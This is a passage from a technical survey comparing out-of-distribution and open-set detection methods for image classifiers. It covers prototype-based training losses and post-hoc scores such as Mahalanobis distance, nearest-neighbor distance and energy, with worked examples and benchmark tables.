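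The airplane had a logit of 1 for cat and 4 for dog. Suppose its distance from the dog average is abnormal with probability 0.9. In a simplified version of OpenMax that adjusts only the top class, the dog logit falls to 0.4 and the remaining 3.6 goes to "unknown", so the softmax over the three classes gives "unknown" about 90%. But OpenMax uses the features the network already has, and ordinary training doesn't make the classes compact.

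### Three losses built on centers

Convolutional prototype learning, which Hong-Ming Yang and colleagues introduced in 2018, makes compactness part of training. Its loss has two terms:

$$L = -\log p_y + \lambda \lVert f - c_y \rVert^2$$

The first term is the usual penalty on the probability of the correct class $y$, computed from distances. It pulls an image closer to its own center than to the others. The second term pulls the image toward its own center even when the first term is already low, so the network can reject an input whose nearest center is too far away. IsoMax has no such term, so it left the familiar image at (3, 0) beyond its center. No term controls where the centers end up. When Xia and colleagues plotted the features of a digit classifier trained this way, two of its digit clusters still overlapped with unfamiliar images.

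Class anchor clustering, from Miller and colleagues in 2021, fixes the centers in advance. The anchor for class $k$ has a 10 in position $k$ and zeros elsewhere, so every pair of anchors is about 14 apart. With $d_k$ as the distance to anchor $k$, the loss is

$$L = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{j \neq y} e^{\,d_y - d_j}\Big) + \lambda\, d_y$$

The first term pushes an image away from the wrong anchors relative to the right one, and equals IsoMax's training loss with a scale of 1. The second term pulls the image toward its own anchor. For rejection, the method multiplies the distance to each class center by one minus that class's probability, and rejects the input if the smallest product is too large. The method can therefore accept an input that lies very close to one center or much closer to one center than to the others.

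Reciprocal points reverse the idea. Chen and colleagues introduced them in 2020 and developed them into ARPL (adversarial reciprocal point learning) the next year. Each class has a learned point $P_k$ that represents what the class is not, and training pushes images of the class away from it. In a feature space of $m$ dimensions, the distance combines a Euclidean part and an angular part:

$$d(f, P_k) = \tfrac{1}{m}\lVert f - P_k \rVert^2 - f \cdot P_k$$

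ARPL gives a class a higher probability the farther an input is from that class's reciprocal point. Another term in the training loss penalizes images when the Euclidean part of this distance exceeds a learned radius, which keeps the known classes in a bounded region. ARPL rejects an input when its largest distance from a reciprocal point is small. One variant also generates artificial images to stand in for unseen classes and trains the network to put them equally far from all the reciprocal points.

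Expanding the square shows what this score measures. The term $\lVert f \rVert^2/m$ cancels in the softmax, as it did for squared distances, and leaves a linear layer with weights $-(1+2/m)P_k$ and biases $\lVert P_k \rVert^2/m$. The rejection score keeps the canceled term:

$$\max_k d(f, P_k) = \tfrac{1}{m}\lVert f \rVert^2 + \max_k z_k$$

where $z_k$ are the logits of that linear layer. ARPL therefore measures familiarity by the length of the feature vector plus the highest logit. With reciprocal points at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), the familiar image at (3, 0) scores 11, and the weak, strange one at (0, 0.2) scores 0.52, which is the right order. But a point at (100, 0) scores about 5,200 and counts as the most familiar of the three. The learned radius restrains training images only, so the rejection rule still accepts unlimited territory.

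### A well-trained ordinary classifier

By 2021, ARPL had some of the best published open-set results, and most new methods reported large gains over an ordinary softmax classifier. In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) questioned whether these gains came from the methods themselves. They trained an ordinary classifier and two versions of ARPL on the field's standard benchmarks, dividing each benchmark into known and unknown classes in five different ways. Accuracy on the known classes and AUROC for detecting unknown ones correlated at 0.95.

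Part of that figure probably reflects differences between the benchmarks, since a difficult one lowers both numbers. On ImageNet alone, across many network designs, the correlation was 0.88 when the unknown classes resembled the known ones and 0.63 when they didn't. Within a single family of networks, it was at least 0.99.

The team then improved the ordinary classifier with longer training, more varied alterations of the training images and slightly softened labels. They also used the highest logit, instead of the top probability, as the familiarity score. The table shows AUROC in percent on two of the benchmarks. The ARPL rows use the variant with artificial images.

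| Classifier | CIFAR-10, 6 known and 4 unknown classes | TinyImageNet, 20 known and 180 unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, from earlier papers | 67.7 | 57.7 |
| Ordinary, better training, top probability | 90.1 | 82.7 |
| Ordinary, better training, highest logit | 93.6 | 83.0 |
| ARPL, as published | 91.0 | 78.2 |
| ARPL, better training | 93.9 | 82.5 |

Better training accounts for 25.0 of the 25.3 points the ordinary classifier gained on TinyImageNet. Across all six benchmarks, the ordinary classifier's average differed from the retrained ARPL's by 0.03 points. Much of the apparent advantage of reciprocal points came from comparing them with a poorly trained baseline. The near-tie also makes sense because ARPL's score already contains a highest logit.

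Vaze and colleagues also built a harder set of tests, the Semantic Shift Benchmark. In one, every image shows a bird and the unknown classes are other species, so a detector can't rely on a change of style. On the harder bird species, the highest logit reached an AUROC of 79.3% and ARPL 75.5%. On ImageNet, ARPL was slightly ahead, 74.0% to 72.8%. The similarity of unknown classes to known ones mattered much more than their number. The harder ImageNet classes lowered AUROC by five to six points, while going from 1,000 to 10,000 randomly chosen unknown classes lowered it by about 0.6.

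In 2024, Wang and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the earlier study, ran the same tests on detectors from open-set recognition and OOD detection. With a standard ResNet-18, the highest logit averaged 94.4% on the OOD tests and 90.3% on the open-set tests, compared with 93.4% and 88.9% for the top probability. The highest logit and the related energy score were the most consistent across tasks. Outlier exposure, which trains on real images that stand in for unfamiliar ones, was nearly perfect on small OOD tests but performed poorly on large ones. Wang and colleagues attribute its earlier success largely to overlap between the stand-ins and the test images.

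They also found that more accurate classifiers were better at OOD detection on small datasets but worse on large ones. Better training may have been enough to match ARPL on the 2021 benchmarks, but it isn't a dependable way to improve a detector at scale. Scoring inputs by their highest logit still showed promise in their large-scale tests.

### Missing features rather than new ones

A threshold on the highest logit works in practice because unfamiliar images seldom have long feature vectors. When Wang and colleagues projected feature vectors into two dimensions, those of unfamiliar images were shorter than those of familiar ones, both for CIFAR-10 and for bird species. By the reasoning behind open space risk, the threshold should be a poor detector, since a logit keeps growing as the feature vector gets longer in the right direction, and the threshold therefore accepts an unbounded region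 of feature space.

Dietterich and Guyer proposed the familiarity hypothesis as an explanation in 2022. Under this hypothesis, these detectors respond to the absence of familiar features, not to the presence of new ones. *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (2023) also uses the word, defining a familiarity score as the number that ranks inputs by whether they belong to any known class.

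If the cat-or-dog network has learned to respond to fur, paws and whiskers, an airplane triggers few of these responses, so its feature vector is short and both logits are low. The wings and engines contribute little because representing them did not help the network classify cats and dogs in training.

If the hypothesis is right, some errors are predictable. A dog mostly hidden behind a sofa shows few familiar features, so it may be wrongly flagged as unfamiliar. A fox has fur, paws and whiskers, so it may pass as a dog, and so may a photograph of a dog beside an airplane. Measuring distance to a center doesn't remove the problem, because the distance is computed from the same features. A loss built on centers could help only if it changed which features the network learns.

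### Centers on a sphere

CIDER, a training method that Ming and colleagues published in 2023, puts feature vectors and class centers on a sphere of radius 1, as IsoMax+ does, but also explicitly pushes the centers apart. Zou, Wan and colleagues describe CIDER's two losses in *Provable Discriminative Hyperspherical Embedding for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. A compactness loss pulls each image toward its class's center, and a dispersion loss separates the centers of different classes.

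Zou and colleagues' own method, DHE, places the centers as far apart as possible before training and then keeps them fixed. In the widest even arrangement of $K$ centers, every pair has a cosine of $-1/(K-1)$. Two centers are 180 degrees apart and three are 120 degrees apart, but the angle approaches 90 degrees as the number of classes grows and is only 90.6 degrees with a hundred.

With CIFAR-100 as the familiar set, DHE had an average FPR95 of 43.5% on five far OOD collections, compared with 48.9% for CIDER, but AUROC was nearly the same (87.8% and 87.4%). Each pass through the training data also took 62% less time. Zou and colleagues support the design with a theorem that relates the rate of missed unfamiliar inputs to the ratio of the spread within classes to the distance between them. Both quantities come from known classes only, so they can't determine where the model will place a particular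 new class.

Researchers disagree about how many centers a class should have. Xia and colleagues used one, arguing that several would let a class spread out and so increase open space risk. Lu, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Mixture of Prototypes for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue that one center can't represent a varied class. They found that under CIDER, some familiar images had almost no similarity to the nearest center. Their method, PALM, gives each class six centers. Its main loss pulls an image toward the five closest centers of its class, with more weight on the closer ones, and away from the centers of other classes. A second loss draws a class's own centers together and pushes those of different classes apart. The centers move slowly during training, as running averages of the images assigned to them.

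PALM and CIDER use learned centers to shape the features during training, but not to score new inputs. PALM's detection score is the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for the spread of the data, and is computed from an earlier layer than the one that training places on the sphere. CIDER's usual score is the distance to nearby training images. Their results therefore provide little evidence about how well the minimum distance to a learned center would work as a score.

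### Adding, removing and moving centers

Two 2026 papers led by the same researcher at Nanjing Normal University let the number of centers vary from class to class. *How to Achieve Prototypical Birth and Death for OOD Detection?* (Peng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduced PID, which changes the number during training. PID splits a center in two if the images around it are much more scattered than is usual for the class. Later it deletes centers that are too close to another class relative to their distance from their own class's other centers. On CIFAR-100, the total number of centers rose to 726 and then fell to 168, an average of fewer than two per class.

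Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning with Adaptive Prototype Manifolds for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, choose the number of centers for each class before training. Their system, APEX, clusters each class's image features from DINOv2, a separate pretrained vision model, and sets the number of centers using a statistical criterion that penalizes extra clusters. They did this because they found that about 9% of PALM's centers nearly coincided with a center of a different class, often a similar one, as with leopard and tiger. APEX also adjusts the final Mahalanobis score, shortening distances to classes whose centers are compact and well separated.

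The table gives FPR95 in percent for networks trained on CIFAR-100. The far average covers five collections, including house numbers and textures. The near average covers four, two of which also have their own columns. PALM appears twice because the 2026 papers report weaker results for it than its own paper does. The main results for APEX omit the CIFAR-10 figure.

| Method | Far OOD, average | Near OOD, average | Resized ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
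|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 83.6 | 87.2 | 86.3 | 88.1 |
| CIDER | 40.9 | 77.9 | 56.9 | 84.9 |
| PALM, own paper | 28.0 | 64.4 | 27.0 | 87.3 |
| PALM, 2026 papers | 33.4 | 66.5 | 28.7 | 89.6 |
| APEX | 29.3 | 63.3 | 26.9 | – |
| PID | 25.3 | 63.6 | 19.3 | 90.0 |

On far OOD inputs, the newer methods miss less than half as many images as the ordinary softmax does. The near OOD average also improves, but most of that improvement comes from the resized ImageNet images, which are from ODIN's code and may contain artifacts from being shrunk. On a second near OOD set of ImageNet images, prepared to avoid such artifacts, PID's FPR95 is 68.9%, compared with 19.3% on the resized set. Without the resized set, PID's average near OOD FPR95 is 78.4%, compared with 87.5% for the softmax.

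On CIFAR-10, PID fails to flag 90% of the unfamiliar images, and its AUROC is 67.7%, compared with 76.3% for the ordinary softmax. In the *OpenOOD* tests that Lu and colleagues ran, PALM and CIDER also scored below the softmax when CIFAR-100 was the familiar set, with near OOD AUROCs of 76.9% and 73.1% against 80.3%. When CIFAR-10 was the familiar set, PALM scored higher than the softmax, at 93.0% against 88.0%. IsoMax+ also did better with ten familiar classes than with a hundred.

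Overlapping labels can't fully explain prototype classifiers' weak results on CIFAR images. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Prototypical Outlier Proxy*, point out that many CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 labels overlap, so some supposedly new images may be fairly familiar. Their own method, POP, did worse than the softmax with CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar set, with an FPR95 of 66.9% against 59.1%. But it also did worse with 200 ImageNet classes as the familiar set, where its AUROC on hard new categories from the Semantic Shift Benchmark was 78.1%, against 79.9% for the softmax.

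### How much the centers contribute

Training around centers accounts for a large part of the far OOD gain on CIFAR-100. To separate the effect of the centers from that of the detection score, Lu and colleagues compared training methods on CIFAR-100 using the same score, based on nearby training images. Contrastive training, which draws images of the same class together in pairs without any centers, had an average far OOD FPR95 of 60.2%. CIDER, with one center per class, had 40.9%, and PALM, with six, had 30.2%. Zou and colleagues also compared contrastive training with CIDER under a shared score, and CIDER did better by about 13 points.

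That gain doesn't appear on every dataset. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set and the Mahalanobis score used for both methods, contrastive training had an FPR95 of 14.6% and PALM had 15.0%. With 100 ImageNet classes as the familiar set, the figures were 32.4% and 33.2%, although PALM's AUROC was about 1.5 points higher.

The position of the centers can matter more than their number. POP fixes its centers so that related classes are close together, and adds a few extra centers that belong to no class. On CIFAR-100, random positions gave an average FPR95 of 63.1%, against 47.8% for positions based on the class hierarchy. The extra centers alone lowered FPR95 only from 54.6% to 52.1%, and the rest of the improvement came when Gong and colleagues combined them with a new loss. POP's score is the length of the feature vector times its highest cosine with a center, which is the highest logit of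 a linear layer without biases, so it isn't a distance either.

The evidence for adjusting the number of centers for each class is weaker. When the APEX team shuffled its chosen numbers among the classes, so that a simple class might get the number meant for a complex one, FPR95 rose from 30.1% to 30.8%, which is less than the reported variation between runs of about 1.3 points. The full system's FPR95 of 29.3% is lower than in the team's own rerun of PALM but higher than the 28.0% in PALM's paper. Published figures for CIDER on the same five collections range from 40.9% to 48.9%, so a gain of a few points over a rerun baseline may not mean much.

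PID's average FPR95 of 25.3% is the best far OOD result here, but it depends on splitting a center when the scatter around it reaches 2.0 times the class average. At 1.9 times, FPR95 was 36.7%, and at 2.1 times it was 38.6%, both worse than PALM with a fixed number of centers. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that this threshold needs precise tuning. The value 2.0 stood out in a comparison on unfamiliar test images, which a developer with only familiar data wouldn't have.

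## How do Mahalanobis and energy scores compare with distances built into the model?

IsoMax+ and the other center-based designs require training the network in a particular way. Many developers can't do that because they start from a large network that another organization trained, sometimes on data it never released. Researchers have therefore developed post-hoc scores, which developers can compute from a finished classifier's features or logits. Computing these scores doesn't change the network's weights, so its accuracy stays the same.

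### Distance in units of spread

The post-hoc score closest to a minimum distance score comes from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. It uses class averages in place of learned centers, and it measures distance relative to how much the data vary in each direction. The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Run the $N$ training images through the network and average the feature vectors of each class. The average for class $k$ is its center, $\mu_k$.
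2. Subtract from each training image's feature vector $f_i$ the center of its own class $y_i$, and compute one covariance matrix from all the differences:
$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (f_i - \mu_{y_i})(f_i - \mu_{y_i})^{\top}$$
3. For a new input with feature vector $f$, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance to every center and keep the smallest:
$$M(f) = \min_k\, (f-\mu_k)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(f-\mu_k)$$
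4. Flag the input if $M(f)$ exceeds a threshold, such as the value that accepts 95% of familiar images.

In the cat-or-dog example, suppose four training dogs land at (5.5, 2), (5.5, −2), (6.5, 2) and (6.5, −2), and four cats land in the same pattern around (0, 0). The centers are still (6, 0) for dogs and (0, 0) for cats. Within each class, the variance is 0.25 horizontally and 4 vertically, so the standard deviations are 0.5 and 2. The table gives distances to the dog center, which is the nearest center for all four inputs.

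| Input | Euclidean distance | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Typical dog (6, 1) | 1 | 0.25 |
| Input A (6, 3) | 3 | 2.25 |
| Input B (8, 0) | 2 | 16 |
| Airplane (9, 4) | 5 | 40 |

Euclidean distance ranks A as stranger than B. Mahalanobis distance reverses the order because A is 1.5 standard deviations from the center, in a direction where dogs vary a lot, while B is four standard deviations away, in a direction where they hardly vary.

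Lee and colleagues justify the score by assuming that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution, with the same covariance for every class. Under that assumption, the class probabilities are exactly a softmax over linear logits, because the term $f^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}f$ is the same for all classes and cancels, as $\lVert f \rVert^2$ did for squared distances. They reasoned that a trained classifier's features might well be Gaussian, since its outputs have this softmax form. The argument is suggestive but not a proof, because other distributions lead to the same form. The assumption gets some support from their finding that choosing the class with the nearest center was about as accurate as the softmax on the three image collections they tried.

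The published results for the Mahalanobis score depend heavily on two additions. The first nudges every pixel slightly in the direction that reduces the distance, then measures the distance again. The second adds up distances from several layers, with weights from a small classifier trained on validation data. For a 34-layer ResNet with CIFAR-10 as the familiar set and house numbers as the unfamiliar one, the plain Mahalanobis score had an FPR95 of 45.5%, compared with 67.5% for the softmax and 13.5% for ODIN. The nudge alone lowered the Mahalanobis figure to 7.7%, the extra layers alone to 8.6%, and both together to 3.6%.

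IsoMax+ reached 3.0% on the same two collections with a single distance from the last layer. That result came from a DenseNet, so the figures can't be used to rank the two methods, but they suggest that training around centers can replace much of the processing done after training. Later researchers have mostly dropped the extra layers and measure distance only in the last layer's features.

### Subtracting a background distance

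The plain Mahalanobis score does worse on near-OOD inputs. In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100 and used CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar set. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 74.9%, compared with 80.1% for softmax.

To find the cause, they split the squared distance into a sum over independent directions:

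$$M_k(f) = \sum_{d} \frac{l_d^2}{\lambda_d}$$

Here $l_d$ is how far the input lies from the center along direction $d$, and $\lambda_d$ is the variance in that direction. Unfamiliar images lay farther out than familiar ones along the 120 directions with the largest variance, but the two groups looked alike along the rest. Dividing by the variance makes all directions contribute similarly to the total, so the many uninformative directions obscure the difference along the informative ones.

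Their remedy, the relative Mahalanobis distance, fits one more Gaussian to all the training data without regard to class and subtracts the distance to its center, $M_0$:

$$R(f) = \min_k\,\big(M_k(f) - M_0(f)\big)$$

The class Gaussians and the background Gaussian are nearly identical in directions where the classes don't differ, so their contributions cancel. AUROC rose to 81.0% on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10.

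The cancellation has a drawback, as the cat-or-dog example shows. The background Gaussian has its center at (3, 0), a horizontal variance of 9.25 and a vertical variance of 4, the same vertical variance as within each class. Input B gets a relative score of 16 − 2.7 = 13.3, and the typical dog at (6, 1) gets −0.97. An input at (6, 10), five standard deviations above the dog center, also gets −0.97, because height has no effect on the score when the vertical variances match. That helps if height is only noise, but it hides any input that is strange only in its height.

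The table shows AUROC in percent for some of the team's other tests. The DNA test includes sequences from unseen classes, and the assistant test includes user requests that an assistant doesn't support. ViT (vision transformer) and BERT are networks pretrained on large datasets.

| Test | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequences, trained from scratch | 53.1 | 69.0 | 66.5 |
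| Assistant requests, BERT as pretrained | 75.5 | 92.0 | – |
| Assistant requests, BERT after fine-tuning | 97.9 | 97.6 | 97.0 |
| CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, ViT after fine-tuning | 94.4 | 93.1 | 92.3 |

Fine-tuning on the familiar classes removed the relative score's advantage in the last two tests. Ren and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning discards the features that all classes share, which leaves the relative score little to subtract. The exception was DNA, where the relative score still did better, at 72.0% against 55.9% for the plain score.

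Pretraining mattered much more than the choice of score. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar set and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar one, even the softmax score rose from 80.1% in the Wide ResNet to 92.3% in the fine-tuned ViT. The center-based methods PALM and CIDER scored below the softmax on near OOD inputs when CIFAR-100 was the familiar set. A developer who trains a center-based network from scratch also loses the benefit of pretraining, which a post-hoc score keeps.

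The DNA test also showed that a classifier's accuracy can improve while its Mahalanobis score becomes less useful as a warning. Between an early and a late stage of training, test accuracy rose from 82.2% to 85.7% while the score's AUROC fell from 66.2% to 53.1%, barely better than chance. Someone monitoring only accuracy would have missed this decline. The relative score improved along with accuracy.

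### The probability of a new class

The relative distance was designed as a practical fix, but it turns out to approximate a quantity with a clear meaning. Linderman, Chen and Linderman (2025), in *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection*, relate it to a Dirichlet process mixture, a statistical model of clusters in which any new point may start a cluster of its own. If class $k$ has $N_k$ training examples, the log-odds that an input belongs to a known class and not a new one are

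$$\log \frac{\sum_k N_k\, p(f \mid \text{class } k)}{\alpha\, p_0(f)}$$

The distribution $p_0$ describes feature vectors from an unseen class, averaged over the possible positions of its center. The number $\alpha$ controls how much prior probability the model assigns to new classes.

Linderman and colleagues prove that, up to a constant, these log-odds are close to $-R(f)/2$ when the features are Gaussian with a shared covariance, the classes are far apart compared with their spread, and each class has many examples. The remaining error is at most a little over $\log K$ for $K$ classes. Choosing a threshold on the relative distance therefore roughly amounts to assuming how common new classes are, and an overseer who expects many of them should set it lower. Overseers can't estimate how common new classes are from the familiar data.

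The model also assumes that the centers of new classes come from the same distribution as those of known classes. This seems reasonable for a fox in the cat-or-dog example, but less so for a broken camera. The approximation also fails in directions where classes don't differ, such as height in the example. The model's distribution for new classes is taller there than the one for known classes, so the input at (6, 10) counts as evidence for a new class, although the relative score ignores its height.

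The same paper tests the assumption of a shared covariance. In a ViT's features, the covariance matrices of ImageNet's thousand classes differed by more than chance would produce. Some classes were wider than average in nearly every direction, and others were narrower. The paper's alternative method estimates a separate covariance for each class but pulls it toward the shared one, because a class with few examples doesn't provide enough data for a reliable estimate. The paper reports that this helps most when classes differ in spread and have relatively few examples.

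### How feature length distorts the Mahalanobis distance

Differences in spread have large practical effects. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) compares two networks on NINCO, a collection of photographs that its makers checked to exclude ImageNet classes. SwinV2-B classifies ImageNet with 87.1% accuracy, and a ViT-B trained with the augreg recipe reaches 84.5%. With the Mahalanobis score, SwinV2-B's FPR95 was 58.2% and the ViT's was 31.3%, so the more accurate network missed almost twice as many unfamiliar images.

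Müller and Hein attribute the gap to the lengths of the feature vectors. In a Gaussian with about a thousand dimensions, nearly all vectors of a class would have about the same length, $\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma) + \lVert \mu_k \rVert^2}$. The ViT's feature vectors roughly fit this pattern, but the lengths of SwinV2-B's varied far more than they would under a Gaussian, both within and between classes.

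A shared covariance can't fit classes whose features spread by different amounts. Suppose one class has feature vectors of length 10 with a sideways standard deviation of 1, and another has length 40 with a standard deviation of 4. The shared variance is the average of 1 and 16, so the shared standard deviation is about 2.9. An unfamiliar image 3 units to the side of the short class is three of that class's standard deviations away, but the score puts it at about one. A familiar image 6 units to the side of the long class is only 1.5 of that class's standard deviations away, but the score puts it at about two. The score therefore rates the familiar image as more unusual than the unfamiliar one.

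In SwinV2-B, images with longer feature vectors tended to get larger Mahalanobis distances, whether or not they were familiar. Many of the unfamiliar images had short vectors, so the detector missed them. Lengthening those vectors made the images easier to detect, and shortening them had the opposite effect. This also explains why Mahalanobis detectors sometimes miss blank, single-color pictures, which should be among the easiest to detect. These pictures activate the network weakly, which often produces short feature vectors.

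Mahalanobis++ fixes this by dividing every feature vector by its length before computing the means, the covariance and the distance. In the two-class example, the unfamiliar image is then about 0.29 from its center and the familiar one 0.15. Both classes have a standard deviation of about 0.1, so the unfamiliar image is correctly scored as farther away. IsoMax+ uses the same operation during training, while Mahalanobis++ applies it to networks trained without it.

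Normalization lowered SwinV2-B's FPR95 on NINCO from 58.2% to 31.3%, the same as the ViT's original figure. Müller and Hein also ran 17 tests with synthetic patterns and noise, and counted a test as failed if more than 10% of the images passed as familiar. SwinV2-B failed ten with the ordinary score and none after normalization.

Across 44 ImageNet networks and five unfamiliar collections, normalization lowered the average FPR95 from 42.5% to 34.9% and helped in 41 networks. Two of the three exceptions were ViTs trained with augreg, including the one above, whose FPR95 on NINCO rose from 31.3% to 35.7%. Its feature lengths were already regular, so normalization had nothing to correct, and discarding the lengths probably lost some information. Like IsoMax+, the normalized score can't distinguish an abnormally long vector from an ordinary one that points the same way.

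### Distance to the nearest training examples

Another response to irregular classes is to drop the Gaussian assumption. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) tested whether the feature vectors of each class were Gaussian and rejected that hypothesis. Their method stores the feature vectors of the training images, scaled to length 1. It scales a new input's vector the same way and uses the distance to the $k$th nearest stored vector as the score, so it needs no class centers or covariance. They used $k = 50$ for CIFAR-10 and $k = 1000$ for ImageNet.

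With the nearest-neighbor score, a class can have any shape. If photographs of dogs form two separate groups, indoors and outdoors, their average would fall in the empty space between them. An unfamiliar image could land near that average and look typical, but its $k$th nearest neighbor would still be far away. PALM's six centers per class address the same problem, and the nearest-neighbor score in effect makes every training image a center. A random 1% of ImageNet's training images, with $k$ reduced to match, worked about as well as the full set, so storing every image isn't essential.

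Normalizing the feature vectors was essential. In a network with contrastive training, FPR95 was 61 points worse without it. Familiar images had longer vectors than unfamiliar ones, and long vectors tend to be far apart even when they point in similar directions, so familiar images looked isolated.

The table shows FPR95 in percent for an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

| Unfamiliar images | Softmax | Energy | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbor |
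|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plants and animals (iNaturalist) | 55.0 | 55.7 | 97.0 | 59.8 |
| Scenes (SUN) | 70.8 | 59.3 | 98.5 | 68.9 |
| Scenes (Places) | 74.0 | 64.9 | 98.4 | 78.2 |
| Textures | 68.0 | 53.7 | 55.8 | 10.9 |
| Average | 67.0 | 58.4 | 87.4 | 54.7 |

The nearest-neighbor score has the best average, but only because of its result on the textures collection. The energy score (explained in the next part) did better on the other three collections and had a higher average AUROC, 86.2% compared with 84.4%. With contrastive training, the nearest-neighbor average fell to 38.5%, so this score also improves when features are trained to form compact classes.

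*CORE* (2026) describes hubness, a problem in high-dimensional spaces where a few stored points become neighbors of a disproportionate share of all inputs. This can make an unfamiliar input look close to the training data. The paper also notes that covariance estimates can break down in high dimensions, so a method that avoids one problem may run into the other.

### The energy score

The energy score uses logits only. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define it for logits $z_k$ as

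$$E(x) = -\log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

The energy score is the negative natural log of the softmax denominator, which is the sum of the exponentiated logits. Higher energy means the input is less familiar. The airplane's logits of 1 and 4 give a sum of 57.3 and an energy of −4.05. Lowering both logits by 10 would raise the energy to 5.95 but leave the softmax probabilities unchanged.

The two scores are closely related. Taking the logarithm of the highest softmax probability gives

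$$\log \max_k p_k = E(x) + \max_k z_k$$

Familiar inputs tend to have low energy and a high top logit, so the two terms partly cancel. In one of the team's examples, a network trained on CIFAR-10 gave a familiar photograph a top probability of 1.0 and a picture of a house number 0.99. Their energies, −11.19 and −7.11, separate the two images much better.

The energy score takes its name from physics, where states with lower energy are more probable. Liu and colleagues treat $-z_k$ as the energy of an input paired with class $k$. Combining these energies across classes gives the input's overall energy, $E(x)$. If the probability density of inputs is proportional to $e^{-E(x)}$, inputs with high energy are rare. They argue that training supports this interpretation because it raises the correct class's logit on familiar data, which lowers the energy.

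However, the training loss doesn't require energy to follow density. The loss depends only on differences between logits, so adding the same number to all of an input's logits shifts the energy by that number but leaves the loss unchanged. Whether energy follows density therefore depends on the layers that produce the logits, and the two-center example shows that these layers can make a large difference.

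Take logits equal to $-d_k^2/2$, where $d_k$ is the distance to center $c_k$. The energy is then

$$E_{\text{dist}} = -\log \sum_k e^{-d_k^2/2}$$

This energy is a soft minimum of the halved squared distances to the centers. If one center is much closer than the rest, the energy is almost exactly half the squared distance to that center. If several are about equally close, the energy is lower by at most $\log K$ for $K$ centers. The energy therefore carries nearly the same information as the minimum distance score.

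As with the squared distances earlier, these logits give the same probabilities as a linear layer. They are lower than the linear logits $c_k \cdot f - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert c_k \rVert^2$ by $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert f \rVert^2$, which is the same for every class and cancels in the softmax. It doesn't cancel in the energy, so the linear layer's energy is

$$E_{\text{lin}} = E_{\text{dist}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert f \rVert^2$$

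The linear energy is lower by half the squared length of the feature vector, so long vectors look more familiar. The table uses centers at (1, 0) and (−1, 0). It includes the familiar image beyond its center and the weak, unfamiliar one from the discussion of IsoMax.

| Input | Linear energy | Distance energy |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar, near its center (0.9, 0) | −0.55 | −0.15 |
| Familiar, beyond its center (3, 0) | −2.50 | 2.00 |
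| Unfamiliar, weak response (0, 0.2) | −0.19 | −0.17 |
| Unfamiliar, far out (10, 0) | −9.5 | 40.5 |

Distance energy strongly flags the far input, while linear energy ranks it as the most familiar of the four. Linear energy correctly ranks the weak input as less familiar than both familiar images, since its energy of −0.19 is the highest in the first three rows. Distance energy gives the weak input slightly lower energy than either familiar image, wrongly ranking that input as more familiar.

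An ordinary classifier has linear logits, so by this geometry its energy score should fail on far inputs. According to the familiarity hypothesis, the score still often works on photographs because unfamiliar ones activate few learned features and so have short feature vectors, like the weak input in the table. Sun and colleagues measured vector lengths that fit this explanation.

But Müller and Hein found pretrained networks in which unfamiliar images had longer feature vectors than familiar ones. In those networks, the extra length would tend to lower linear energy and make unfamiliar images look familiar. A short vector tends to raise linear energy, but in SwinV2-B it lowered the ordinary Mahalanobis distance, and length does not affect normalized scores. These differences may be one reason why the ranking of the scores changes so much from one network to the next.

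The original tests used a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and evaluated it on six unfamiliar datasets. Energy lowered the average FPR95 from softmax's 51.0% to 33.0%, but raised AUROC by only a point, to 91.9%. Mahalanobis distance had a worse FPR95, 37.1%, but a better AUROC, 93.3%. When the training set was CIFAR-100, FPR95 was 73.6% for energy and 54.0% for Mahalanobis distance. The Mahalanobis figures come from a modified version of the score that has settings to tune and an extra classifier to train, while energy needed neither.

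Liu and colleagues also trained the network further to give high energy to a large set of assorted web images, which lowered FPR95 on CIFAR-10 to 3.3%. This version is no longer post-hoc, and because it relies on stand-ins for unfamiliar data, it has the weaknesses already described for outlier exposure.

### Recent comparisons

No score performs best on every network. The table shows FPR95 in percent from Müller and Hein's comparison, averaged over the five unfamiliar collections. The second ResNet-50 had contrastive training, and the last row averages all 44 networks.

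| Network | Softmax | Energy | Nearest neighbor | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 43.4 | 35.5 | 40.0 | 41.6 | 26.7 |
| ViT-B, augreg | 46.5 | 33.7 | 54.3 | 25.7 | 28.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 72.0 | 95.9 | 67.8 | 49.5 | 52.0 |
| ResNet-50, contrastive | 54.0 | 47.3 | 47.0 | 95.5 | 44.5 |
| Average of 44 | 52.7 | 53.0 | 48.9 | 42.5 | 34.9 |

Mahalanobis++ comes closest to winning consistently. It was the best of 16 methods in 30 of the 44 networks, and its average was 7 points lower than that of the best method outside the Mahalanobis family (lower is better). Like Mahalanobis++, the nearest-neighbor score discards feature length, but it did 14 points worse on average, so accounting for the spread of the data also appears to help. The relative Mahalanobis distance averaged 41.8%, or 38.9% after normalization. Energy, which had beaten the softmax by 18 points on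 CIFAR-10 in 2020, was no better than the softmax here.

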